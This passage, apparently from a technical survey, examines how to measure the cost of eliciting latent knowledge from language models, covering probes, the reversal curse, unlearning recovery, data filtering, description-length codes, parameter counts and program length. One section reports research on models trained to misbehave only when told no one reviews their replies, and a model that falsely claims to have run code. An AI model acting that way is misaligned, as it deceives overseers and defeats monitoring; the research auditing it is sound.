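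The average accuracy was 9.7%. A third of the birth dates were right, probably because the birth date always came straight after the name, but the models did poorly on everything else. Larger models and up to 1,350 passes through the biographies didn't help. When each person instead had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%. Even with one biography each, accuracy rose to 86.6% when the questions about half the people were added to pre-training instead of being saved for fine-tuning.

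Probes suggest why. In the models trained on single biographies, a probe could hardly predict the employer until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped from about 2% to nearly 100%. The model had linked the employer to the preceding sentences rather than to the person. After training on varied biographies, a probe could predict all six details almost perfectly as soon as the person's name appeared.

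Under a definition based on fine-tuning, the first kind of model doesn't count as knowing where a person works, since even fine-tuning on about 300,000 questions and answers about other people failed to bring the fact out. But the same model will output the employer if the prompt contains the biography up to that point. The person's name might be enough if the model could recite the biography before answering, because each sentence leads to the next. Calderon and colleagues' test for encoded facts, which supplies the original text up to the answer, would find these facts with almost no effort.

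### Facts that work in only one direction

Varied wording does not solve a related problem, the reversal curse, in which a model trained on a fact in one order fails to recall it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, each in 30 paraphrases. For some facts, every paraphrase put the description before the name, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model then supplied the name 96.7% of the time when a new question contained the description, but supplied the description 0.1% of the time when given the name. It also failed on facts that put the name first when the question contained the description.

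On these reversed questions, the model gave the correct name no more probability than a random name from the training data. More sampling would therefore not have helped, unlike in the cases where Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found a trace of an identifier by sampling. Yet the model can reverse a statement that appears in the prompt, so it is capable of the inference.

This suggests a slower way to get the answer, by asking about every candidate name and checking whose description matches. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when they gave it those parents and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but couldn't say who her son is. Someone with a list of 1,000 celebrities could find him by asking about each one's parents, which would take up to 1,000 questions. The number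 of questions grows with the number of candidates, and someone with no list would have to search much further.

The reversal curse depends on how a model learned. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model with a different training objective, answered about 80% of reversed questions in a task where Llama answered none. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues greatly reduced the curse in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) by training on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. Large training sets also state many facts in both orders, which may be why Calderon and colleagues found a much smaller gap in GPT-5.

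### A fact together with a way of asking

The direction of a question also seems to affect whether facts return after unlearning. Yoon and colleagues made a model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, then asked it for an author's full name given details such as place and date of birth. They compared fine-tuning on other questions about the same ten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, with fine-tuning on questions asking for different authors' full names. The second kind had the same form as the test questions.

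Training on questions about other authors consistently restored more of the forgotten names than training on questions about the same authors. With one unlearning method, the former restored names after a few updates, while the latter restored none even after many. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to similar sentence structure. The reversal curse may also explain it, because the unsuccessful data gave the forgotten name and the birthplace in the opposite order from the test. Either way, a full name such as Al-Kuwaiti's is practically impossible to infer from other authors' names, so the successful training must have revealed it.

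The results also depend on how the question is worded and how the answer is scored. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), models that seemed to have forgotten facts when asked in the wordings used for unlearning still revealed them when asked in new paraphrases. Their loss on the facts was 2.82 nats lower than that of a model that had never learned them (a reduction of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7). Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuning restored unlearned models' accuracy when they had to choose a letter from A to D, but restored it less fully when the score depended on the probability of the answer's text.

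The general form therefore has to include the question. Let $C_E(M,F,q)$ be the lowest cost of any procedure in $E$ that makes $M$ answer question $q$ about fact $F$ correctly. "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" and "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" concern the same fact, but for GPT-4 the cost is often higher for the second question. An engineer cares about the cost for questions that users are likely to ask. Someone who wants to be sure a model has forgotten a fact needs the cost to be high for every $q$, including questions nobody has thought of.

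### What learning speed is evidence of

When no independent facts are available for a held-out test, researchers often look at how fast a model learns. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's model eventually learned 98.4% of the identifiers that sampling had found, compared with 69.7% of the others. Learning also peaked earlier for the identifiers found by sampling, at more than twice the rate. The difference remained after they adjusted for how often the terms and identifiers appear in the biomedical literature.

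Faster learning might reflect knowledge of the fact itself or only of something related. The identifiers are not always arbitrary. In the Gene Ontology, the study's second vocabulary, the identifiers for the nucleus (GO:0005634) and the mitochondrion (GO:0005739) start with the same digits. A model that had already learned that such terms can share their first digits would have less to learn about each one. It would also be more likely to produce the right identifier by chance in 50 samples, so this related knowledge could explain both the trace and the faster learning.

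A held-out test in the same study helps separate these explanations. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi fine-tuned the model on 400 Gene Ontology terms and tested it on 379 others that it had originally got wrong. It got 22 of these right at some point in training, nearly all of them among the 40 or so terms with a trace. If the training had taught only general patterns in the identifiers, more of the terms without a trace should have improved. The traces therefore seem to reflect some knowledge of the particular identifiers, although the patterns might also help a model that only partly knows an identifier.

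The test also missed many of the facts that sampling had found, since the model never gave the right answer for at least 18 of the terms with a trace. Fine-tuning can even remove correct answers. Of 43 Gene Ontology terms the model had originally got right, it got 24 wrong at some point during training, and it lost terms missing from the training data faster than those included in it.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment on learning speed. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical in both languages. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only model in the same way. When they trained all three on Korean text, the formerly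 bilingual model learned much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same speed.

The models' outputs were nearly the same before this training, so the difference must have come from something left in the weights. But the experiment doesn't show how much Korean was left. The model might have kept whole constructions and facts, or only a good way of representing Korean characters, which would speed up learning of any Korean text. Testing whether a model kept a particular fact would require comparing it with a model that lacks the fact but has all the related knowledge.

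Deeb and Roger raise the same problem of a missing baseline. If an unlearned model recovers its accuracy in 100 fine-tuning steps, we can only judge whether that is fast by knowing how many steps a similar model that never learned the facts would need. Excess description length uses a better unit, bits instead of steps, but doesn't supply this comparison.

Slow learning is also weak evidence that a model has lost a fact. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) measures forgetting by how long a model takes to relearn the data. But a developer can make fine-tuning harder without removing any information. Deeb and Roger tested a model that its developers had modified to resist fine-tuning. After trying many training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

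### Suppressed and filtered knowledge

A model never trained on a body of knowledge provides the missing baseline. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text about certain sensitive topics in biology. They also gave a model trained on the ordinary data further training meant to suppress its knowledge of those topics. The suppressed and filtered models did about equally badly on questions about the topics, so their scores alone could not show which of them had the knowledge.

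After fine-tuning on encyclopedia text unrelated to the topics, the suppressed models quickly began to answer correctly again, which shows that they had kept the knowledge. The filtered models did not improve. Training on relevant text also took far longer to work on the filtered models, which still resisted it substantially after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier researchers had undone other safeguards in several hundred steps or fewer.

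The gap also appears with medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from pre-training and found the filtered models about ten times more resistant to fine-tuning than a model that had unlearned medicine. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well on medical text as a model trained on unfiltered data with about a seven-thousandth of the computation.

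These costs are probably much higher than the cost of teaching a single missing fact. Filters remove background knowledge along with the tested facts, and O'Brien and colleagues' stronger filter discarded more than 8% of all pre-training documents. Fine-tuning such a model has to teach it much of a field. A model that knew the field except for one fact could learn that fact from far less text, so its elicitation cost might be hard to distinguish from that of a model that was suppressing the fact.

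## Ways to measure elicitation cost

Experimenters have measured elicitation cost in samples, training steps, labelled questions and tokens of text, and converting between these units requires further assumptions. The main candidates for a common unit are labelled examples, bits, trained parameters, program length and computation. Most experiments don't count the search needed to find a procedure that works.

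### Labelled examples

A count of labelled examples means little until someone fixes how well the model has to do after training on them. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, start from a target loss $\varepsilon$. If $L(n)$ is the expected loss on new data after training on $n$ examples, their $\varepsilon$ sample complexity is

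$$\min\{n : L(n)\le\varepsilon\}$$

One way to measure elicitation cost is to count the labelled examples a small classifier needs to reach a chosen loss. One experiment used this measure to compare three representations of handwritten digits, or ways of turning the images into numbers for the classifier to learn from: raw pixels, the output of a network trained to compress such images, and the output of a network trained on photographs. With 60 labelled images, the classifier did best with the compression network. With 31,936, it did worst with that network and best with the photograph network. The ranking at a fixed number of examples therefore depends on the number chosen. To reach a loss of 0.1, the classifier needed 3,395 images with the photograph network, 31,936 with raw pixels, and more than the largest number tested with the compression network. When only 60 images are available,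 the measure gives "more than 60" for all three, so it doesn't rank them prematurely.

Counting examples treats them all alike. A yes-or-no label counts the same as a page of worked solution. A label the model already predicts with near certainty counts the same as one to which it assigns almost no probability, although training on the first can hardly change the model.

### Prequential coding

Measuring in bits distinguishes between these labels. With the best possible code, transmitting a label to which the model gives probability $p$ takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, which is the model's loss on that label. A label with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with probability 0.87 takes only 0.2.

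Prequential coding, also called online coding, extends this to a whole dataset. A sender has the inputs and their labels, and a receiver has only the inputs. They start with identical copies of a model and agree on a training procedure.

1. The sender encodes the first label using the current model's probabilities, and the receiver decodes it with the same model.
2. Both train their copies on that example, which keeps the copies identical.
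3. They do the same with the next label, and continue to the end of the dataset.

The total cost is

$$\mathrm{MDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)$$

where $\theta_{i-1}$ is the model's weights after the first $i-1$ examples and $\ell$ is its loss in bits on label $y_i$ for input $x_i$. MDL stands for minimum description length, though the sum is only the length under this particular code. The receiver ends up with a trained model although the sender never transmitted any weights. In practice nobody sends anything. The experimenter adds up the losses during the first pass through the data, taking each one before the model trains on that example.

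Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, applied this to probes. They repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison of real and random part-of-speech tags on ELMo. They sent the labels in blocks of increasing size, retraining the probe after each block. These are the results for a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Code length, real tags (kilobits) | Code length, random tags (kilobits) |
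|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors only) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the random tags took almost twice as many bits as the real ones, even though the probe was more accurate on them. Accuracy alone would suggest that the word vectors encode random tags better than grammar. The probe could learn the random tags only by seeing a great many words, and each word it had not yet seen added bits to the code. On layer 1, the accuracies differ by less than six points, but the code lengths differ by a factor of five.

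Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Accuracy ranked layer 1 above layer 2 with one random seed and below it with another, while the two layers' code lengths stayed well apart. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for random tags than for real ones with eight of the ten probe sizes and shapes tested, but code length was never shorter for the random tags. Voita and Titov got a clear difference between real and random tags without tuning the probe's size, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to shrink their probes to get one.

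They checked the result with a different code, the variational code, in which the sender transmits the probe's weights explicitly and spends fewer bits on weights that need little precision. With this code, describing the real tags on layer 1 took 85 kilobits, and describing the random ones took 470. The method also removes units that the probe doesn't need, which cut the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random tags.

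Even a short code length has to be compared with a control. On a larger set of sentences, encoding part-of-speech tags took 192 kilobits with ELMo's layer 1, 294 with a copy whose upper layers had random weights, and 462 with the word vectors alone. More than half of layer 1's saving over the word vectors therefore came from mixing in the surrounding words, which a network with random weights also does.

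### Surplus and excess description length

Whitney and colleagues noticed a drawback of the total code length. If the labels can't be predicted perfectly, every further example adds some bits, so the total keeps growing with the dataset. The total also ranks representations differently at different dataset sizes. In their part-of-speech experiment, ELMo's layer 0 had the shortest code after 461 examples and by far the longest after 474,838.

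Their surplus description length (SDL) counts only the loss above the target:

$$\mathrm{SDL}(\varepsilon)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\big[L(i)-\varepsilon\big]_+$$

where $[c]_+$ is $c$ if that is positive and zero otherwise. Once the loss falls below $\varepsilon$ and stays there, more data adds nothing. At 474,838 examples the total code for ELMo's layer 2 was 24% longer than for layer 1, but its surplus above a loss of 0.1 was about 2.6 times as large. Most of the total had gone on bits that both layers would always need.

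SDL requires enough data to reach the target, and a researcher fine-tuning a language model may have only a few hundred examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, replace the target with the loss that the final model actually achieves on held-out test data. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights when training ends, which may be after many passes through the data. The final model would need $n\cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ bits to encode $n$ fresh examples. Excess description length is what the sender spent beyond that:

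$$\mathrm{EDL}=\mathrm{MDL}-n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\big]$$

Spreading the subtracted term evenly over the $n$ examples gives the second form. Each example contributes the amount by which the model at that point in training did worse than the final model does on new data. Donoway and colleagues interpret the sum as the predictive information that training has moved from the data into the weights.

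Suppose a model's loss on four successive examples is 3.0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 bits, and its final test loss is 0.2. The labels cost 3.8 bits to send, four fresh ones would cost 0.8, and EDL is 3.0 bits. Nearly all of it comes from the first example. Now suppose the loss falls in a straight line from 3.0 to 0.2 bits over 1,000 examples. The average is 1.6 bits, so the labels cost 1,600 bits and EDL is about 1,400. The two models start and finish with the same loss, and their costs compare as follows:

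| Measure | Sudden drop | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Total code length (bits) | 3.8 | 1,600 |
| EDL (bits) | 3.0 | 1,400 |
| SDL above a loss of 0.5 (bits) | 2.5 | about 1,120 |
| Examples needed to reach a loss of 0.5 | 1 | about 890 |

When Donoway and colleagues relate the two measures, they write SDL with the lowest loss the model could possibly reach, $L^*$, as the target. The final model can't beat $L^*$, so

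$$\mathrm{EDL}=\mathrm{SDL}+n\,\big(L^*-L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\big)\le\mathrm{SDL}$$

If the best possible loss in the straight-line case were 0.1 bits, SDL would be 1,500 bits, compared with an EDL of 1,400 bits. The difference between them per example approaches zero as the amount of data grows without limit, provided that training approaches the best possible loss.

Because EDL uses the achieved loss, it is about zero both for a training run in which the model learns nothing and for a run on a model that could already do the task well. A low EDL is therefore evidence of a latent ability only if performance also rose a lot. EDL also depends on the training procedure, since a lower learning rate usually keeps the loss high for more examples. In the general form, the comparison must include only procedures that get the model to report the fact or perform the task to a set standard, because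 a useless procedure would otherwise always have the lowest EDL.

### Random labels, diagnostic examples and formats

Donoway and colleagues use several simplified models of learning to show what EDL measures. In the simplest, every label is an independent random draw. With four equally likely labels, no model can do better than 2 bits per label on new data. Sending a thousand labels takes 2,000 bits, and encoding a thousand new ones with the final model would also take 2,000, so EDL is zero. The model may have memorised all thousand training labels, but this doesn't help it predict new ones. If memorising makes it overconfident on new inputs, the test loss rises above 2 bits per label and EDL becomes negative.

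For Hewitt and Liang's random tags, by contrast, EDL would be large and positive, because what a probe memorises about them helps in the test. This is the right result, since a list of arbitrary tags takes a lot of information to teach.

A diagnostic example, by contrast, rules out many possibilities at once. Suppose the model gives equal weight to eight possible rules, and each rule predicts a different label for a certain input. Encoding the correct label takes 3 bits and eliminates seven rules. If the remaining rule predicts everything else perfectly, the final loss is zero and EDL is 3 bits. If the eight rules also predict eight different labels for every other input, knowing the right rule saves 3 bits on each later question. A pre-trained model may be in a similar position when it could continue a text by translating, summarising or answering it, and a single example shows which one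 the user wants.

Donoway and colleagues also claim that a label can carry more information about the rules than its own entropy, which is true only when the label happens to be surprising. If one of eight equally likely rules predicts "yes" and the rest predict "no", a "yes" gives 3 bits and identifies the rule, but it comes up one time in eight. Averaged over both answers, the label gives 0.54 bits, and no yes-or-no label can average more than 1 bit.

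The format of the answers can distort the measurement. Suppose every training answer begins with "The answer is", and the model needs 10 bits to encode those words the first time and none afterwards. Each answer itself takes 0.2 bits throughout training. EDL is then 10 bits, all from the phrase. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that carry the answer, or teaching the format separately beforehand.

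Their measure can also understate learning on a narrow topic. A rule that saves 10 bits on 1% of the inputs lowers the average loss by only 0.1 bits. Anyone looking for hidden knowledge of that topic would have to test on questions about it, because a general test set would make the measured saving a hundred times smaller.

### How the bits grow with the data

Whether the bits come early or late may indicate whether training is revealing an ability or teaching it. With the sudden drop above, EDL per example is 2.6 bits if training stops after one example, 0.75 after four, and about 0.003 after a thousand, because later examples add almost nothing to the total.

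EDL behaves differently on a task with many separate parts. Suppose the task has 100 parts, each example covers one at random, and seeing a part once improves the model's later predictions on it by 3 bits. After 20 examples, EDL is 0.26 bits per example, because the model has seen few of the parts that will come up in the test. EDL peaks at 0.9 at around 179 examples, when the model has seen most of the parts, and falls back to 0.3 by 1,000 examples, because nearly every example is now a repeat. Donoway and colleagues therefore expect EDL to rise and then fall when training teaches the model something new, and to fall steadily when training elicits what the model already knows.

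They report that experiments on Llama, Qwen and TinyStories models support this for arithmetic and reasoning. They also varied prior knowledge directly by teaching a model the relevant skill in advance, for example multiplication written with operators. A task that had looked like teaching then looked like elicitation, and the information it required fell by a factor of 10 to 100. This is the strongest evidence for the method, because the researchers knew which model had the skill. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that, on tasks including science questions, reading comprehension and instruction following, a few bits in a single example were in many cases enough to elicit a large share of a model's best performance. Teaching a model to a similar level took orders of magnitude more bits.

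The shape of the curve is less conclusive by itself. A skill with only one part would show no rise if a single example was enough to teach it from nothing. A latent skill with a complicated format could show a rise, because the model would have to learn the parts of the format.

### Trained parameters

Another way to limit what fine-tuning can teach is to let it change only a few weights. An earlier paper by Donoway and others, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), selects weights at random, trains those and freezes the rest. It measures the share of the performance gap that this recovers:

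$$\frac{\text{score with } k \text{ trained weights}-\text{original score}}{\text{score after full fine-tuning}-\text{original score}}$$

Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The share recovered follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained weights grows. These counts are upper bounds, because choosing the weights better might achieve the same recovery with fewer.

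The numbers of parameters trained for elicitation are very small by the standards of ordinary fine-tuning. The usual way to train fewer parameters is LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small matrices added to it. According to *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), LoRA recovers a median of 98% of the improvement from full fine-tuning while training 3–13% as many parameters as the model has. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 3% is 240 million. The tasks differ, so the comparison doesn't show that LoRA wastes nearly all of its parameters, but the number it trains clearly doesn't measure how much the model had to learn.

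Converting a parameter count into bits requires knowing how much each parameter can store. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 3.95 bits per parameter for full fine-tuning on random data, close to the 3.6 that earlier work found for models trained from scratch. If each of a few scattered weights can store as much, 100 of them hold about 400 bits and 10,000 hold about 5 kilobytes. Four hundred bits can't contain both the rules of arithmetic and the vocabulary of word problems, so most of what a model does after training only 100 weights must come from the frozen weights.

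Actual use seems to fall well below this capacity. Donoway and colleagues found that methods that train fewer parameters start to do worse than full fine-tuning once EDL exceeds a threshold number of bits per trained parameter. This threshold was roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits when the training elicited an ability and more than 1 bit when it taught one. They have no theory of why. If these figures hold, a skill needing 10 bits to elicit would take 100 to 1,000 parameters, while one needing 10,000 bits to teach would take at most 10,000. A thousandfold difference in bits would become only a 10- to 100-fold difference in parameters, so parameter count is a less sensitive measure.

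The count also depends on the kind of training. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) nearly matches the performance of full fine-tuning with updates that are often smaller than a kilobyte, but only for large models trained by reinforcement learning, where the model tries answers and gets a reward for good ones. Training on written solutions did not work as well with updates of that size. One possible reason is that the model learns from rewards only which of its own attempts to repeat, whereas a written solution also contains someone else's wording, which takes room to store. The size of the update also doesn't account for the many attempts needed to produce it.

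*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the number of trained parameters to look for behaviour that a model shows only in rare circumstances. The researchers trained five versions of a small Qwen model to misbehave, for example by leaving out obvious warnings, but only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the replies. Each version had a control that behaved well regardless. Ten standard attacks, which either supplied part of the model's reply or asked it to play a different character, failed to distinguish the versions from their controls.

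The researchers then trained all ten models on blatant examples of the misbehaviour, without the system prompt that triggers it. With 5% of the LoRA parameters trainable, every model with the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its control. With too few trainable parameters, neither the model nor its control learned anything, and with too many, the difference between them disappeared. The difference was largest at 3–10% for most behaviours, but at 10–50% for one in which the model stopped before finishing a list.

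The method also works with other behaviours as the control. A larger Qwen model sometimes reports having run code that it never ran. Other researchers had discovered this behaviour only through a large automated search over prompts. Training 5% of the adapter produced 64% as much of it as training the whole adapter. For angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which the same search had not found, the figure was zero. The training examples took the place of the search, but an auditor has to suspect a behaviour to write examples of it. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method gives a false alarm or misses a behaviour. A behaviour that is easier to learn might also need fewer parameters, and the experiment on the larger Qwen had no control model to rule this out.

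### Program length

Prompts, training data and changed weights all become comparable if each is part of a computer program. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task $T$ at performance $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that performance with access to the model:

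$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

The shortest program that performs the task without the model has length $C(T_\delta)$. The difference, $C(T_\delta)-C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$, is the information that the model contains about the task. This is close to a formal definition of what a model knows, but nobody can compute it. Any working program that uses the model gives an upper bound on $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$, but finding $C(T_\delta)$ would require writing the shortest possible program for, say, school mathematics from scratch.

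The superficial alignment hypothesis originally held that a language model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training teaches it only which style or format to use with users. People had argued for it by pointing to how few examples fine-tuning needs, how few parameters it has to change, or how much a good prompt achieves. Critics replied that a few examples don't bring a model to its best performance. To clarify the hypothesis, Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate it as the claim that many tasks of practical interest would take a very long program without the model but only a short one with it. They don't specify how short, but instead plot performance against program length.

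They build three kinds of program. The first contains a compressed prompt, the second contains compressed training examples and trains the model on them when it runs, and the third contains the values of added parameters. The second kind uses prequential coding directly, decoding each batch with the current model and then training the model on it. Its length is greater than the MDL above, though, because it has to include the questions as well as the answers. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training examples at intermediate lengths, and parameters at the longest.

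A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, about the size of a short paragraph of plain text) was enough for Olmo 3 32B, an open model, to score 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without adaptation, the pre-trained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. Going from 72.2% to 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits, roughly 275 times as many. Both critics and defenders of the hypothesis could cite these results, depending on the performance they require.

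Repeating these measurements at different stages of training helps distinguish whether a model has an ability from how easily that ability can be elicited. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo, the best score that any program achieved on GSM8K was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pre-training. The low score with random weights, which served as a control, shows that the programs could not supply the mathematical ability on their own. But the pre-trained model needed a program of about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) to reach its best score, and the smaller SmolLM3 needed about 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes). After post-training, the later stages that turn a pre-trained model into an assistant, programs longer than 10,000 bits scored little better, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues report that strong performance required less than a kilobyte.

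Part of the drop may have occurred because the post-training data included the training sets for GSM8K and for the instruction-following test, which would move information from the program into the weights. A fall in program length after further training therefore doesn't show whether the training revealed an ability or taught it. The gigabytes for SmolLM3 are also a loose upper bound, since they come from storing changed weights in full. The whole GSM8K training set used to produce those changes takes up about 30 million bits. Recording the changes at even one bit for each of the model's 3 billion parameters would take a hundred times as much.

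### Computation and search

L-knowledge adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, but task complexity does not include running time. A short program can take a lot of computation, for example if it trains the model for a week on a few examples or has it reason at length before every answer. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it writes and about six for each token it trains on. Fine-tuning a model with 32 billion parameters on a million tokens takes a one-time total of about $2\times10^{17}$ operations. Having it reason for 1,000 tokens takes about $6\times10^{13}$ operations per answer, so fine-tuning takes less computation overall if someone asks more than about 3,000 questions.

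Computation is a poor guide to how much information a procedure supplies. Training a model on the same sentence for thousands of steps uses a lot of computation but supplies very little information. A program that prints a stored list of answers supplies all of them with almost no computation.

The cost of search is harder to measure, because it covers everything someone did before they had a procedure that worked. Vergara-Browne and colleagues state that they measure only the final program, not the process that generated it, which used a full training set and many settings for each method. EDL likewise assumes that the sender and receiver have already agreed on a training procedure. The omitted information is often small. Choosing the best of 1,000 settings adds at most about 10 bits, which is little compared with 4,358 bits. But the sudden drop is only 3 bits, so the choice of settings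 could account for all of it unless the researcher tests on data not used to choose them.

The search for a procedure that works can take more time and money than any other part of elicitation. A single run in the five-behaviour experiments of Kane and colleagues took between 14 and 89 minutes on one graphics processor, but covering the different behaviours, controls and numbers of parameters took 993 runs and 291 hours. A reported cost should therefore state whether it applies to someone who already knows what works, and so needs only one run, or to someone who has to search.

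### The price of a single fact

EDL compares the training labels with fresh ones, so it measures only learning that carries over from one example to another. It works well for skills. It also works well for bodies of facts that a model holds but doesn't output, because training on some of the facts can bring out the others.

EDL can be misleading when a model lacks the facts being tested. Suppose a model has never learned the identifiers of 200 medical terms, and each identifier takes about 14 bits to encode because it could be any of some 19,000. If the identifiers follow no pattern, encoding all 200 during training takes 2,800 bits, and encoding 200 new ones afterwards would take another 2,800. EDL is the difference between these totals, so it is zero, even if the model can now recite every identifier it trained on. Now suppose another model knows the identifiers but has stopped giving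 them. If its first label takes 14 bits and each later one takes half a bit, its EDL is 13.5 bits. The model that already knew the facts therefore has the higher EDL, but the fall in its test loss from 14 bits to half a bit identifies it.

For one isolated fact, the only fresh examples are rewordings of the same question. Teaching a model the identifier takes about 14 bits on the first example and almost none after that. Revealing an identifier the model already knows takes just as many if the model initially gave the right answer a probability of 1 in 19,000. The loss before any training is more informative, since it is under 6 bits when the right answer has a probability of 1 in 50, but a model that suppresses a fact thoroughly won't show even this sign of knowing it.

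In any of these units, a limit low enough to rule out teaching one fact would also rule out most of the procedures that reveal one. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated in later work that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so seven trained parameters could hold the identifier. A program that prints the identifier is only a few characters longer than one that prints nothing, and the choice of programming language changes the length by more than that.

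## Where to set the threshold

A threshold has to work for isolated facts, which take only a few bits to teach, and for skills, which can take vastly more. Four cases show how the possible rules differ:

- *The capital of France.* Almost any language model gives it when asked.
- *Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.* GPT-4 could name her as Tom Cruise's mother, but it could not name her son.
- *Myrorak's element.* Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, made up Myrorak and its element, zoridium. No model could know this fact beforehand, but a prompt with one sentence can supply it.
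- *Translation from English to French.* Vergara-Browne and colleagues raised the score of the pre-trained Olmo 3 7B from 22.63 to 34.43 with a program of 3,992 bits. The score, BLEU, measures how closely a translation matches a reference.

Four rules for setting the threshold give these results:

| A model knows what it reports after | Capital | Pfeiffer's son | Myrorak's element | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
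| training on a small fraction of its pre-training data | known | known | known | known |
| much less work than a control needs | known | unclear | not known | known |
| training in which the cost per example falls throughout | no curve to read | known | known | known |
| work that a stated actor could afford | known | known, given a list of candidates | known only if the actor has the sentence | known, given a few examples |

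### A small fraction of the pre-training data

The Codex definition sets its limit on fine-tuning data well below the amount used in pre-training. For an isolated fact, this excludes almost nothing. A sentence stating Myrorak's element takes about 20 tokens. If pre-training used 15 trillion tokens, the sentence is

$$\frac{20}{15\times10^{12}}\approx 1.3\times10^{-12}$$

of the total, or roughly a trillionth. Fine-tuning may have to repeat it. In Zhou's experiment Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, typically needed about four updates on a pair of sentences to give a new fact a probability of 0.9 among eight possible answers. That is still only about 160 tokens. A limit of one millionth would allow 15 million tokens, enough for 750,000 such sentences, so every isolated fact would count as known. The same budget would also get the model to state a false element for Myrorak.

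Lowering the limit doesn't solve the problem. For a model pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens, a limit of less than a trillionth would exclude the sentence about Myrorak, but it would leave fewer than 15 tokens for eliciting a skill, hardly enough for one example translation. The limit also depends on the size of the training set. At one billionth, the same model gets 15,000 tokens of fine-tuning, and one pre-trained on 15 billion tokens gets 15. Myrorak's element would count as known only for the model with the larger training set, although it appears in neither training set.

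The rule works better for translation, which involves thousands of words and constructions. Olmo's 3,992 bits (499 bytes) are too few to hold even a small French dictionary, so nearly all its French must have come from pre-training. But a few examples may be enough to teach a skill that follows one simple pattern, such as reversing the words of a sentence, and the limit fails for such skills as it does for facts.

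### The saving over a control

Another rule compares the elicitation cost for the model $M$ with the cost for a control $M_0$ that lacks the fact:

$$\text{saving}=\frac{C_E(M_0,F)-C_E(M,F)}{C_E(M_0,F)}$$

The saving is 1 if $M$ reports the fact with no extra work, and 0 if $M$ needs as much work as the control. For Myrorak's element the saving is about 0, because a model that has never encountered the fact needs about as much work as the control.

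Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), used this method on himself. He learned series of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite them twice without a mistake, waited, and then timed how long he took to relearn them to the same standard. He calculated the time saved as a percentage of the original learning time, leaving out the time spent on the recitations, which even a perfectly remembered series requires. The saving was 58% after about 20 minutes, 33.7% after a day and about a fifth after a month. The method could therefore detect memory of a series he could no longer recite.

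A saving above zero is too low a standard for knowledge, though. After a month, Ebbinghaus needed about four fifths of the original work to relearn the syllables, and few people would say that he still knew them. If the threshold were a saving of 50%, he would have known them for about an hour.

Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, prove that under one assumption the saving equals the fraction of the memory that remains. Suppose that study strengthens a memory at a constant rate $\nu$, that a list first takes time $L$ to learn, and that a fraction $f$ of the memory's strength survives until relearning, which takes time $L_t$. Both sessions end at the same strength, so

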